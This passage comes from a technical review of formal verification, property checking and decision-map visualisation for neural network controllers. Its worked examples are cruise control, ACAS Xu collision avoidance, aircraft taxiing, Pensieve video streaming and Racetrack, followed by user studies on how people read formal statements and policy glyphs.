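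### A guarantee for an unlimited time

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns the same idea into a general method. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving statements about programs that control physical systems. An engineer first uses it to prove that a rule about permitted actions keeps the system safe forever. A verifier then checks that the network follows the rule in every state where the proof applies.

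One example is cruise control. The network receives the distance to the car in front and the relative speed, and chooses an acceleration every 0.1 seconds. If the maximum braking is B, a car closing at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2B) to avoid a crash. With B = 100 in the model's units, a car closing at speed 25 needs a distance of 3.125, so at a distance of 5 it is still safe. If it coasts for one step, the distance falls to 2.5, and even full braking can't prevent a crash.

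Standard verifiers accept only linear constraints, but this rule contains a squared term. Teuber and colleagues first replace the curve with straight segments and collect every linear region of the network that might contain a violation. They then test each region against the exact curve and discard the false alarms. This produces a complete list of unsafe regions, whereas Reluplex returns a single point per slice.

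A plot of distance against relative speed shows these regions in red for a network with four layers of 64 units. About 3% of the network's inputs led to an unsafe action. The plot also shows a simulated drive that crashes after passing through a red patch near distance 5 and closing speed 25. Because there are only two inputs to plot, this one map covers every state in the analysed range.

Teuber and colleagues also used the map to repair the network. They retrained it twice, each time starting about 13% of the training runs inside the red regions. They could then prove the network safe for a trip of any length, except at distances below 0.08, where they suggest a backup controller that brakes.

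They also analysed vertical collision avoidance networks of the same size as Julian and colleagues'. The intruder was in level flight, and the analysis covered the full range of the other inputs, with 6 to 40 seconds to go.

| Previous advisory | Result | Unsafe regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0 | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | 0 | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1500 ft/min | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
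| Climb at 1500 ft/min | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1500 | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1500 | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2500 | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2500 | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network issues a descend advisory to a climbing pilot, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The "safe" results for two networks exclude "clear of conflict" advisories, which made up two-thirds of the violations that Julian and colleagues found. Teuber and colleagues also found counterexamples for these two networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

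This method can be much faster than following the system step by step. On the cruise control benchmark, the best of four step-by-step tools took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, starting from 0.009% of the states. Teuber and colleagues' tool proved safety from all the states, for an unlimited time, in 124 seconds. But someone must already have proved a suitable rule. Such rules exist for braking and some aircraft manoeuvres. It is harder to imagine one for a policy like Pensieve, because what happens after its decisions depends on an unpredictable network connection.

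### A taxiing aircraft, cell by cell

When no such rule is available, an engineer can divide the state space into cells and calculate which cells lead to which. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. (This is Sydney Katz. The first author of *Reluplex* is Guy Katz.)

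The aircraft's state consists of two numbers, its distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the runway. The controller instead receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, and no engineer can write down which of all the possible images look like a runway. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a generator, to produce such images from the aircraft's state and two extra numbers that account for other differences, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle.

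They then drew a map in four steps:

1. Divide the plot of position and heading into 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 in total.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angle over every state in the cell and every image the generator can produce for it.
3. Use those angles to work out all the cells the aircraft could be in at the next step, rounding outwards.
4. Colour the cells beyond the runway's edge red. Then colour any cell red if it can lead to a red one, and repeat until nothing changes. The rest are grey.

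An aircraft that starts in a grey cell is guaranteed to stay on the runway. A red cell is inconclusive, because the analysis rounds outwards and so includes moves that the aircraft might never make. Most of the runway is grey. The red cells on it are near the edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. Many of these are probably real failures. For example, an aircraft 9 metres from the centre and pointing 20 degrees outwards drifts towards the edge at 1.7 metres per second. The runway ends 10 metres from the centre, so the aircraft has about 0.6 seconds to turn.

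A second set of plots runs forwards in time, starting from every position on the runway and every heading within 10 degrees of straight, and colours the cells the aircraft could have reached after each step. The coloured area shrinks towards the centre line and stops changing after 16 seconds. Once the area stops changing, the aircraft can never leave it, so this guarantee has no time limit either. The method works well here partly because the controller keeps steering back to the centre, which shrinks the area faster than rounding enlarges it. In a system without this correction, the rounding errors would build up.

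Both guarantees hold only for images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. They left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. This removed unrealistic images from the proof, but it could also have removed some realistic ones.

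To test the generator, they calculated how far each training image was from the closest image it could produce. Even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. The generator therefore reproduces the training images closely, but this test doesn't show how well it would reproduce new ones. A second generator, trained differently, did much worse and seemed to produce only images of the gaps between the centre-line dashes. A map based on that generator would have looked just as authoritative but would have covered hardly any images with a dash in view.

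### Success probability by starting state

The maps so far show what can happen, however unlikely. Many systems involve chance, and an engineer wants to know how often the policy succeeds. The Racetrack benchmark has a slippery road, so an attempt to change speed sometimes fails and the car carries on as before.

Suppose the car in the earlier example is at speed 2 and each attempt to brake fails 10% of the time. With one free cell ahead, it has to brake successfully twice in a row, so it stops in time with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. With two free cells the probability is 89%, and with three it is 98%. A decision map would show "brake" in all three states.

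Statistical model checking estimates such probabilities by running many simulations and counting the successes. In deep statistical model checking, as Mazouni and colleagues describe it, the trained network chooses the action at every step of the simulation. The method treats the network as a black box, so the network's size and type don't matter, but it requires a formal model of the environment that a computer can run. Groß and colleagues describe an earlier tool, TraceVis, that draws the results for Racetrack. It shows the probability of reaching the goal from each starting state, and users can go from this overview to individual runs.

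The guarantee is statistical. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a probability to within ε, with a risk of error of at most δ, takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs. For an accuracy of one percentage point and a 5% risk, that is about 18,400 runs from each starting state. A map of all 606 free cells on the largest track, at one starting velocity, would need about 11 million runs, and up to about 30 of its estimates could still be off by more than a percentage point on average. To be 95% confident in the whole map at once, an engineer would need about 50,500 runs per cell. Each estimate also applies only to the state its runs started from, so a map with gaps between starting states has the same weakness as a sampled decision map.

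The estimates also depend on how the simulated environment models chance. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in random wind. The airship didn't crash in a test of 30,000 time steps, but when they verified the network against every possible sequence of gusts, they found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The dangerous sequences were so rare under the random wind that the test never produced one. A map of success probabilities based on the same wind would probably have shown very high values.

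Both results are correct. If real wind behaves like the simulated wind, the airship is very unlikely to crash. If gusts tend to come in a particular order near buildings or hills, the simulated success rate is weak evidence of the real one.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu closed loop

ACAS Xu is the best test of whether individually sound decisions keep a system safe when made in sequence, because researchers had spent years proving properties of its networks one decision at a time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran tried to prove that the whole system avoids collisions. They chose the most favorable conditions they could, assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

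Their method works backwards from the collision:

1. Divide all the collision states into small sets according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings. The first attempt used 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the two aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, and run the networks on each grid point to see whether they would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
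4. Discard the states where they would not, and repeat from step 2 with the rest.
5. Stop when no earlier states remain, or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. The second outcome means that an ordinary encounter can end in a collision.

The rounding in step 3 changes the system slightly, so Bak and Tran replayed each collision they found on the original networks without rounding. They usually had a real collision within a minute. They describe four in detail, with speeds in feet per second:

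| Encounter | Own speed | Intruder's speed | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder from the side | 140 | 1113 | 58 s | The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the aircraft was too slow |
| Intruder from behind | 114 | 1100 | 61 s | The system turned the aircraft into the intruder's path |
| Fast aircraft | 964 | 1198 | 75 s | The system kept ordering a right turn in the last few seconds |
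| Slower intruder | 111 | 390 | 159 s | The advice jumped from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

In the second encounter, the aircraft would have been safe without any advice. Given their positions and speeds at the start of the trace, it and the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. The intruder started behind and to the left, but it would have crossed behind the aircraft and passed it on the right. After seven seconds the system advised a weak right turn, and it kept advising right turns until the two were 254 feet apart.

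An inspector would have had trouble predicting this collision. For the first ten seconds, every advisory fit the commonsense pattern of turning away from an intruder on the left. Sotoudeh and Thakur's maps had raised suspicions about turns towards an intruder behind the aircraft, but this collision began with a turn away from the intruder. The single-decision property proved in *Reluplex* does not apply either, because it concerns an intruder directly ahead, and this intruder was never directly ahead.

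The fourth encounter probably has a different cause. The angle to the intruder runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so when the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, this input jumps from one end of its range to the other. The advice switched at exactly that moment. On a decision map with this angle as an axis, the states just before and after the jump would be at opposite edges, so an inspector would have to compare the edges to notice the abrupt change in advice.

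These collisions are rare. Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random simulations of encounters at the same altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, the rate was about one in 21 million. Most collisions involved a very slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two, but the figures are clear.) The speeds in the second encounter, about 68 and 650 knots, are within the range the networks were designed for, but few real encounters will combine such speeds. The networks also come from an early prototype, so the result doesn't show that a later version of ACAS Xu is unsafe.

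The random simulations would not have shown how far the problem extends. In the encounters with changing altitude, the fastest aircraft to collide in a simulation was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. In that collision, the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart, just within the 500-foot limit that counts as a collision.

When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1000 and 1200 feet per second, their method found no path to a collision. Checking all 3.7 million cases took 32 minutes. This proves the whole closed loop safe for every intruder speed and angle of approach, but only if the system rounds its inputs, with positions rounded to 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. An operator would have to fly that version to rely on the proof.

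## Turning a pattern in a map into a proved statement

A pattern on a decision map may hold only on the slice of states the map shows. To check whether it holds more widely, an engineer can state it as a property over a larger set of states and use a verifier to search for a counterexample.

For example, the streaming policy has three inputs: the buffer b, the throughput t and the share r of the viewer's data allowance already used. On the slice at r = 0, every state with t above 0.65 is "high", which suggests that a fast connection always gets high quality. To test this, the engineer lets b and r run from 0 to 1 and t from 0.65 to 1, and asks for a state where "low" wins. One such state is b = 0.5, t = 0.7 and r = 1, where "high" scores 0.4 and "low" scores 0.75. The statement becomes true for every r if the threshold rises to 0.875. If the threshold stays at 0.65, the statement is true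 only for viewers who have used at most a tenth of their allowance, a limit the slice can't show because it fixes r at 0.

### The bit rate that Pensieve never ranks first

Earlier studies had found that Pensieve almost never chose two of its six bit rates, even when conditions seemed ideal for them. These studies used a limited set of recorded connections, so Pensieve might still have chosen those rates under other conditions. Dethise and colleagues turned the observation into a property for one of the two rates, 1200 kbps.

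They began with the conditions that should suit the 1200 kbps rate best: measured throughput was constant at 1200 kbps, the previous chunk was at the same rate, and the buffer was neither especially full nor empty. The solver found no state in this set where 1200 kbps had the highest probability. They then removed as many conditions as they could while the proof still held. In the final version, measured throughput over the four most recent decisions is 1200 kbps, and every other input is unbounded.

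The paper's introduction drops the throughput condition and claims that no input makes this rate the most likely choice. The result described later is narrower because it fixes four of the 25 inputs at exactly 1200 kbps, so it doesn't strictly cover a connection measured at 1190 or 1210 kbps. The network's scores change continuously, so the result probably extends slightly to either side, but the proof doesn't establish how far. Proving the property for a range such as 1100 to 1300 kbps would have been more useful, if the solver could do it.

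"Never ranked highest" is also weaker than "never played", because the published version samples its action, and a rate ranked a close second can have a probability of almost 50%. To prove that a sampling policy almost never plays 1200 kbps, an engineer could search for a state in which every other score is less than 4.6 above the score for 1200 kbps. If no such state exists, the probability of 1200 kbps is below 1% throughout the set.

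A simple calculation suggests that the missing rate is a real fault. On a steady 1200 kbps connection, chunks that average more than 1200 kbps eventually empty the buffer. Mixing 750 and 1850 kbps can reach the same average but loses reward at every switch. Holding 1200 kbps is therefore the best long-run choice and earns 1.2 per chunk, against 0.75 for a policy that settles at 750 kbps. Real connections fluctuate, which justifies some caution, but hardly in every state where four measurements have been steady.

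The published Pensieve maps could not have shown this fault, because they colour only 300 and 750 kbps. On a map with all six rates, it would appear as a missing colour, and a reader would have to check the legend to notice it.

### Point properties and symbolic properties

Much of the earlier work on policies like Pensieve starts from a single state. Dethise and colleagues took a recorded state in which Pensieve gave several bit rates a high probability, and calculated how far the inputs could move before the top-ranked rate changed. The answer was 4.2% of each input's range if all the inputs could move at once. In an artificial state with constant throughput and an average buffer, it was 8.1%. They also proved that no change in the listed sizes of the next chunk would alter the decision in either state. (That is useful to know when drawing a map, since those sizes are six of the 23 held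 inputs, but two states are a small basis for ignoring them.)

Zangooei and colleagues call these point properties and object that each one covers only the region around one state, and that somebody has to know which states are worth checking. In image classification, a labelled dataset supplies both the points and the right answers. A streaming policy has no such dataset, because nobody knows the best action in each state before training.

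They put the work of Dethise and colleagues in this category. The category fits the checks just described, but not the 1200 kbps proof, which fixed only the action in advance and left 21 inputs free.

A symbolic property leaves the action open as well, by comparing two runs of the same policy. The first run starts from a state x, and the second from x + s, where s is a list of small changes to the inputs. If π(x) is the action chosen in state x, the property has this form:

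- for every x in the chosen range and every allowed s, f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

Here f measures the unwanted change in the action and d is the tolerance. The actions need a numerical order, so Pensieve's six bit rates become levels 0 to 5. Zangooei and colleagues use two versions:

- **Robustness.** Every input may change by up to ε in either direction, and f is |π(x) − π(x + s)|. A small measurement error must not cause a large change of action.
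- **Monotonicity.** One input may rise by up to ε while the others stay the same, and f is π(x) − π(x + s). A rise in that input must not lower the action by more than d.

(The general formula for monotonicity in the paper subtracts the other way round, which would forbid increases instead. The case studies follow the version above.)

An engineer can write a monotonicity property without knowing the right bit rate for any state. They only need to know that more bandwidth should never make the policy choose a lower bit rate.

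### How the comparison works

Verifiers work best when the question names the winning action, and here it could be any of them. Zangooei and colleagues built a tool called diffRL that splits the question up:

1. Place two copies of the network side by side, and feed the second copy the inputs of the first plus s.
2. List every pair of actions that would break the property.
3. For each pair, ask a verifier whether any x and s make the first action top-ranked in one copy and the second action top-ranked in the other.
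4. If some pair is possible, the verifier's answer is a counterexample. If every pair is impossible, the property holds.

The split is exact, because a violation has to involve one of the listed pairs.

With this method, an inspector would not have to notice which way a line slopes to find the buffer fault in the two-input streaming policy, which sometimes drops to low quality as the buffer fills. The verifier has only one pair to check, "high" before the buffer rises and "low" after it. With ε = 0.01, it could return b = 0.345, t = 0.6 and a rise of 0.01. The score of "high" then falls from 0.255 to 0.245, below the 0.25 score of "low". If the engineer limits the buffer to 0.375 or more, the fault lies outside the range and the verifier can prove the property.

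On a decision boundary, two actions share the top score, so a query that accepts ties can find "high" and "low" in the same state without any change in the buffer. The query in Zangooei and colleagues' paper accepts ties. Accepting ties cannot produce a false proof, but it could flag a policy that correctly jumps from a very low bit rate to a very high one as throughput rises. Requiring each winning action to lead by a small margin would remove these false alarms.

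### Pensieve, CMARS and Aurora

For Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues checked that higher throughput does not lower the bit rate, that a fuller buffer does not lower it, and that small changes to all the inputs do not move it far. They set ε to 0.01 and d to three levels. By their definition, a violation is a change of more than d, but their list of forbidden pairs also includes changes of exactly three levels. For throughput, the six forbidden drops are:

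- from 4300 kbps to 1200, 750 or 300
- from 2850 kbps to 750 or 300
- from 1850 kbps to 300

A proof therefore still allows drops of one or two levels, and these can accumulate. Three small rises in throughput could take the bit rate from 4300 to 1850, then to 750, then to 300 kbps, without breaking the property. With zero tolerance, no small rise could lower the bit rate, so neither could a large rise made up of small ones.

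The two trained versions of the policy had layers of 128 and 64 units. Each query ran on the middle 60%, the middle 80% and the whole of every input's range, with a limit of 600 seconds per run. At 60% and 80%, the verifiers settled most queries, and for the buffer property the answer was usually "safe". Over the whole range, many more queries timed out. In the larger network, a few throughput violations remained at the end of training, and some queries that had been safe earlier in training became unsafe. A proof applies to one set of weights, so an engineer has to repeat it after every update.

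The restricted ranges cover much less of the input space than their percentages suggest. With 25 inputs, the middle 60% of each range contains about three millionths of the total volume (0.6²⁵), and the middle 80% contains 0.4%. Which inputs are excluded matters more than the volume, because the restriction cuts off both ends of every range. At 60%, a proof that Pensieve handles a fuller buffer sensibly does not apply to the emptiest fifth of buffers, where a bad choice is most likely to freeze the video.

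The smaller network achieved almost the same reward as the larger one but left about 45% fewer queries unresolved. An operator who plans to verify a policy therefore has a good reason to train a small network.

CMARS divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users. It has 19 inputs and chooses one of 15 or 30 allocation levels, depending on the version. Zangooei and colleagues checked that it does not give a group much more capacity when other groups' demand rises, that it does not give a group much less when its signal gets worse, and that it is robust to small errors. The first two checks, for monotonicity, each needed 28 queries for 15 levels and 105 for 30. The robustness check needed twice as many.

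The most striking counterexample is a lightly loaded network with few active devices and no recent service failures. CMARS allocates 3 of the 30 available units of capacity there, but changing the inputs, which run from 0 to 1, by at most 0.001 raises the allocation to 29. Measurement noise could easily cause such a small change. In another version, a small change cuts the allocation from 9 units to 1 while the network is moderately busy.

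A general-purpose solver, Gurobi, settled every query for the versions with two hidden layers but timed out on some queries for the versions with three. Other verifiers then settled some of those, and on one three-layer version Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi. Zangooei and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN finished every query for the three-layer, 30-level version, yet found fewer violations than Marabou. Taken literally, this means the two verifiers disagree about at least one query. An engineer can settle the disagreement without trusting either tool by running the network on Marabou's counterexample.

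Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over a network. Its output is a continuous number, which raises the sending rate if positive and lowers it if negative, so there are no pairs of actions to list. The network gives the average of this number, and Aurora then draws the actual value at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Zangooei and colleagues counted a violation when a small change moved the average from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25 in a situation that gave no reason to slow down. (They put the chance that two such draws would have opposite signs in this order at about 40%. Their formula gives 48%.)

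On the middle 70% of each input's range, all three verifiers proved all three properties. On the full range, Gurobi found a counterexample to every property, and the other two verifiers timed out. Because there are nine inputs, the region where the properties were proved is only 4% of the full input volume, and every violation lies outside it. These results are for a version of Aurora retrained with ReLUs, because many verifiers cannot handle the original's smooth activation function.

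Some counterexamples may describe states that never occur. The queries let recent speeds and download times vary independently, although in reality each pair must be consistent with the size of a chunk. Zangooei and colleagues suggest narrowing the range when a counterexample is impossible. As with the three-colour maps, impossible combinations don't undermine a proof. But satisfying all three Pensieve properties doesn't show that a policy is good, because a policy that always streams at 300 kbps would satisfy them.

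### Properties proposed by a tool

Instead of starting from a question, an engineer can let software extract statements from the network. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, did this for one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks:

1. Run the network on 384,221 states and record which units are active in each layer.
2. For each layer, train a decision tree that predicts the advisory from those units. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule of the form "if these units are active and those are not, the advisory is clear of conflict".
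3. Discard any rule that fails on the recorded states.
4. Ask Reluplex to prove the rest. If it finds a counterexample, fix more units in the rule and try again.

This produced 25 candidate rules in under five minutes. One, for "clear of conflict", covered 109,417 of the recorded states, or 28%. Reluplex proved a version of it in under five minutes, after two rounds of tightening.

A pilot can't interpret a rule about units in the fifth layer, so Gopinath and colleagues translated such rules into ranges of inputs. From the large rule they derived 3,600 smaller ones that each describe one convex region, and proved each in about a minute. They fitted a box inside each region. In one box, the intruder is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away at an angle of 96 to 144 degrees, the aircraft flies at 414 to 507 feet per second, and the advisory is always "clear of conflict".

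Experts on the system confirmed that properties found this way were valid and new to them. However, this box also fixes the intruder's heading at −162 degrees and its speed at 300 feet per second, so it is a slice with three free inputs, whereas a map has two. Gopinath and colleagues also drew boxes from rules that they could not prove in 12 hours, and they don't separate proved from unproved boxes in their examples.

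They also found that the advisory is "clear of conflict" at any speed of either aircraft when the intruder is 48,608 feet away, directly behind and on a heading of −162 degrees. A map drawn at fixed speeds leaves out all the others, but for that one position and heading, an inspector doesn't need to check them.

The extracted rules can also speed up a proof. Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove one ACAS Xu property directly. Gopinath and colleagues first proved that a rule in the fifth layer guarantees the required advisory, and then that every state the property covers satisfies this rule. The two steps took seven minutes in total.

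The weakness of this approach is that the tool extracts what the network does, whether or not that behaviour is right. If the network always turns towards an intruder in some region, the tool can prove that it does. Somebody still has to read the extracted rules and recognise the bad ones. Even specialists make mistakes when they write such statements down. Gopinath and colleagues had to issue a corrected version of their paper because it misdefined the three ACAS Xu properties they had checked.

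### People misjudge formal statements too

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell what a formal statement guarantees. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw a small grid on which a robot played capture the flag, and a set of rules in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about what must happen and when. Participants judged whether a robot that followed the rules was certain to win. They could answer that it was, that no route satisfied the rules, or that some permitted route would lose.

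The rules came in three formats: the raw formula, an indented English translation and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. On average, they got 45% of 30 questions right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

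Participants tended to accept the rules, so they did well on valid cases but were wrong more often than right when the rules permitted a route that could lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped checking once they found one winning route. Those familiar with formal methods did a little better, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to fix this by making people work through examples. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". One of these groups also got immediate feedback on whether its routes obeyed the rules. A control group answered without drawing routes. The experiment was completed by 55 people, who each answered ten of these two-choice questions.

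| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, although the exercise took roughly twice as long. The overall average of 65% isn't clearly better than the earlier experiment's result either, because guessing between two answers gives 50%.

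When the rules were flawed, participants who wrongly accepted them were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed them. They had found some routes that followed the rules and won, and inferred that all such routes would win, which is the same mistake as trusting a sampled plot. One participant took a better approach in principle and searched as a verifier does, by imagining a robot that was trying to get caught and checking whether the rules would stop it.

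Other studies suggest something similar. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), by Greenman and co-authors, studied learners and researchers and found several misconceptions about linear temporal logic, a related language. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such statements, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the papers' own authors. Siu told MIT News that researchers confuse precise meaning with being understandable to people.

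These experiments probably overstate the problem for the properties in this section, because participants had to work out every route that a set of timed rules permits, while a property such as "a fuller buffer never lowers the bit rate" describes a single decision. Simple statements can still go wrong in smaller ways, such as a range that omits the dangerous states or a tolerance that is too loose. Computer-chosen examples may help people catch these errors. Hurley and colleagues propose showing people borderline cases that only just satisfy a statement. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, use simple example behaviours to help people check that a formal requirement means what they intended, and report up to 10.83 times less manual effort than existing methods.

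### What maps and properties each catch

Checking a property can reveal faults that no inspector would see on a map. The thin strip of "high" in the modified toy policy fell between the samples of a grid and could be too thin to see even in a drawing of the exact map. But that policy chooses "high" at t = 0.3065 and "low" at t = 0.307, which breaks the rule that more throughput should never lower the quality. A verifier checking that rule would find the violation even if nobody suspected the strip was there. The jump from 3 units to 29 in CMARS would also be hard to find on a map, since an engineer drawing slices of the 19-dimensional input space would need luck to pick one that passes through it.

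A verifier checks only the properties somebody thought to specify. Sotoudeh and Thakur had no particular reason to ask whether an intruder behind and to the left could prompt a left turn until they mapped ACAS Xu and the region stood out. Maps also show where a decision boundary lies, which monotonicity and robustness properties don't determine. Pensieve's choice of 300 kbps with six seconds in the buffer and a connection of almost 1250 kbps may be too cautious, but it violates neither kind of property. An engineer could catch it with a verifier only by specifying how good the picture should be in that state, and would probably think to do so only after seeing the map.

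Maps and property checks also work well in alternation. A suspicious region on a map gives the engineer a property to check at other values of the held inputs. A counterexample supplies a complete state, so the engineer can draw the next map with the other inputs held at that state's values instead of at averages that may never occur together. For CMARS, a map drawn through the lightly loaded state would help show whether the jump to 29 units is confined to a thin sliver or marks the edge of a large region.

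## What people read from the maps, and how much they trust them

A region on a map leads to a property check only if a reader finds it suspicious. The fourth premise of the inspection argument is that a competent reader would notice a fault the map shows. But that reader rarely has a correct map to compare with, so they have to rely on visual cues and a general idea of what the policy should do.

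### What an inspector looks for

In collision avoidance, a mirrored encounter should get mirrored advice, so an inspector can look for differences between left and right. Sotoudeh and Thakur used symmetry as one of their cues in finding the faults in ACAS Xu. But the inspector has to mirror the inputs that are held fixed too. The map for a previous advisory of "weak left" should mirror the map for "weak right", which comes from a different network. Neither map has to be symmetrical in itself, and an inspector who expects it to be will see faults in a sound policy.

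Another cue is an island, an area of one action inside an area of another. In a streaming policy, an island of 300 kbps inside an area of 1850 kbps would mean that a slightly slower connection gets a better picture, which is hard to defend. On a race track, however, an island may be correct, because a car beside a corner may have to steer differently from a car one cell away.

When the actions have a natural order, an inspector can also look for missing bands. We would expect a band of 1200 kbps between 750 and 1850, and a band of "weak left" between "clear of conflict" and "strong left". Where a band is missing, a tiny change in the inputs causes a large change of action. The most abrupt borders separate opposite actions, such as "strong left" and "strong right". Some of these borders are unavoidable, because an aircraft that meets an intruder head-on has to turn one way or the other, so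 the two areas must meet somewhere.

Differences between two versions of a policy can be hard to see from their maps. Suppose retraining raises the score of "low" in the two-input streaming policy from 0.25 to 0.30. The area of "high" shrinks from 51.6% to 47.3% of the square, and the two versions disagree only in a strip at most 0.05 tall along the old boundary. The maps look almost the same side by side, but a third map that colours only the disagreements would make the strip obvious. A program can compute this third map exactly by intersecting the polygons of the other two, though the inspector still has to decide which version is right inside the strip.

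The original version of that policy passes every check that applies to a single map. Its map is symmetrical, with one solid area of each colour and no islands, and with only two actions it can't have a missing band. But in the left half, the policy wrongly becomes more cautious as the buffer fills. The symmetry is the warning sign, because the policy should not treat a nearly empty buffer and a nearly full one the same way. An inspector will notice this only if they think about what the axis means.

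### Three ways to draw a decision

Groß and colleagues tested how well people read pictures of a policy for Racetrack, a benchmark in which a car moves over a grid. At each step the car can accelerate by one unit in any of eight directions or keep its velocity, so the policy has nine actions. The network gives each action a score, its estimate of future reward, and the policy picks the action with the highest score. The network also receives distances to the walls and the goal, but these follow from the car's position, so choosing a position and a velocity determines every other input.

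The tool can draw the scores in each state as one of three symbols, which Groß and colleagues call glyphs. The Chosen Action glyph is a coloured drop whose tip points in the direction of the chosen acceleration, or a black disc if the car keeps its velocity. The Directional Aggregation glyph is a similar drop that points in the average of all the directions, weighted by their scores. The Q-Glyph shows all nine scores, with a ring in the middle for keeping the velocity and eight triangular spikes around it for the accelerations. A spike points outwards for a positive score and inwards for a negative one.

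The simpler glyphs leave out information that an inspector may need. The Chosen Action glyph looks the same whether two actions score 90.1 and 90 or 90.1 and −90. The Directional Aggregation glyph has a worse flaw, because its eight directions cancel out when every action has the same score. It is a black disc whether the actions all score 90 or all score −90. A car that will succeed whatever it does therefore looks the same as one that is about to crash whatever it does, and only the Q-Glyph distinguishes them.

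### How well 20 specialists read the glyphs

Groß and colleagues recruited 20 people who already knew about policies and how to train neural networks. The participants read a manual and spent an hour or two with the tool. They began with multiple-choice questions about single policies, such as which regions a policy was weak or undecided in, and answered 84% correctly.

They then used Q-Glyphs to compare several versions of a policy and look for regions where further training had made it worse. They judged 80% of a list of candidate regions correctly, and when they had to find such regions themselves, 95% of their answers were correct.

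The 95% seems to measure something different from the 80%, so it is not necessarily the better result. A participant who names one obvious region and overlooks four others has still given only correct answers. To test whether a reader would notice a fault, we need the share of all faulty regions that participants found, which Groß and colleagues don't report. The 80% is closer to what the premise requires, and it means that participants misjudged one candidate region in five even when somebody had pointed it out.

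Participants also chose the best of nine values for the discount factor, a training setting between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. Of their answers, 43% were 0.95 and 38% were 0.99. Groß and colleagues consider both values good. (These percentages fit nine and eight answers out of 21, so one participant may have named two values.) Participants said 0.95 was best for finding the shortest path, and the car got stuck less with 0.99.

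Some arithmetic supports them. If the goal is worth 100 points, a car 20 steps away gains 1.8 points by moving one step closer when the discount factor is 0.95, but only 0.8 when it is 0.99. At 60 steps, the gain is 0.2 points for 0.95 and 0.5 for 0.99. With a factor of 0.95, a car far from the goal therefore gains almost nothing by moving closer, so a small error in the scores can leave it standing still.

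The final comparison used policies from training runs that differed only in their random seed. Groß and colleagues report that every participant found where the quality differed, but they give no figure.

The tool stacks the glyphs of different versions to compare them, with one layer per policy. Participants mostly rated the tool positively, and the difficulties they reported were mainly with these stacks. The scores of two versions often differ only slightly, so their glyphs have similar colours and blend together. The tool darkens the gaps between layers to separate them. Most participants (55%) preferred the Chosen Action glyph, which hides near-ties, while 30%, mainly the more experienced ones, preferred the Q-Glyph.

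### What the accuracy figures leave open

These results support the premise that trained people can read a policy from a picture. But the study had no control group that used a table of success rates or ordinary test runs, so we don't know how much the glyphs helped. The paper also doesn't report what score a participant would get by guessing. And the glyphs show the network's own scores, not proofs. In every state drawn, the action shown is exactly the one the network chooses, because the tool runs the network there, but the scores are estimates, and some, such as those below −1500, were badly wrong.

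A bigger difference from real inspection is that the questions told participants what to look for. Someone approving a policy doesn't know whether it has a fault. Suppose 10 out of 100 policies have a visible fault, and an inspector classifies 80% of both the faulty and the sound ones correctly. They approve 72 sound policies and 2 faulty ones, so 2.7% of the approved policies are faulty, compared with 10% before inspection. If the same inspector notices only 40% of the faults because nobody has told them to expect any, they approve 6 faulty policies, and the share rises to 7.7%.

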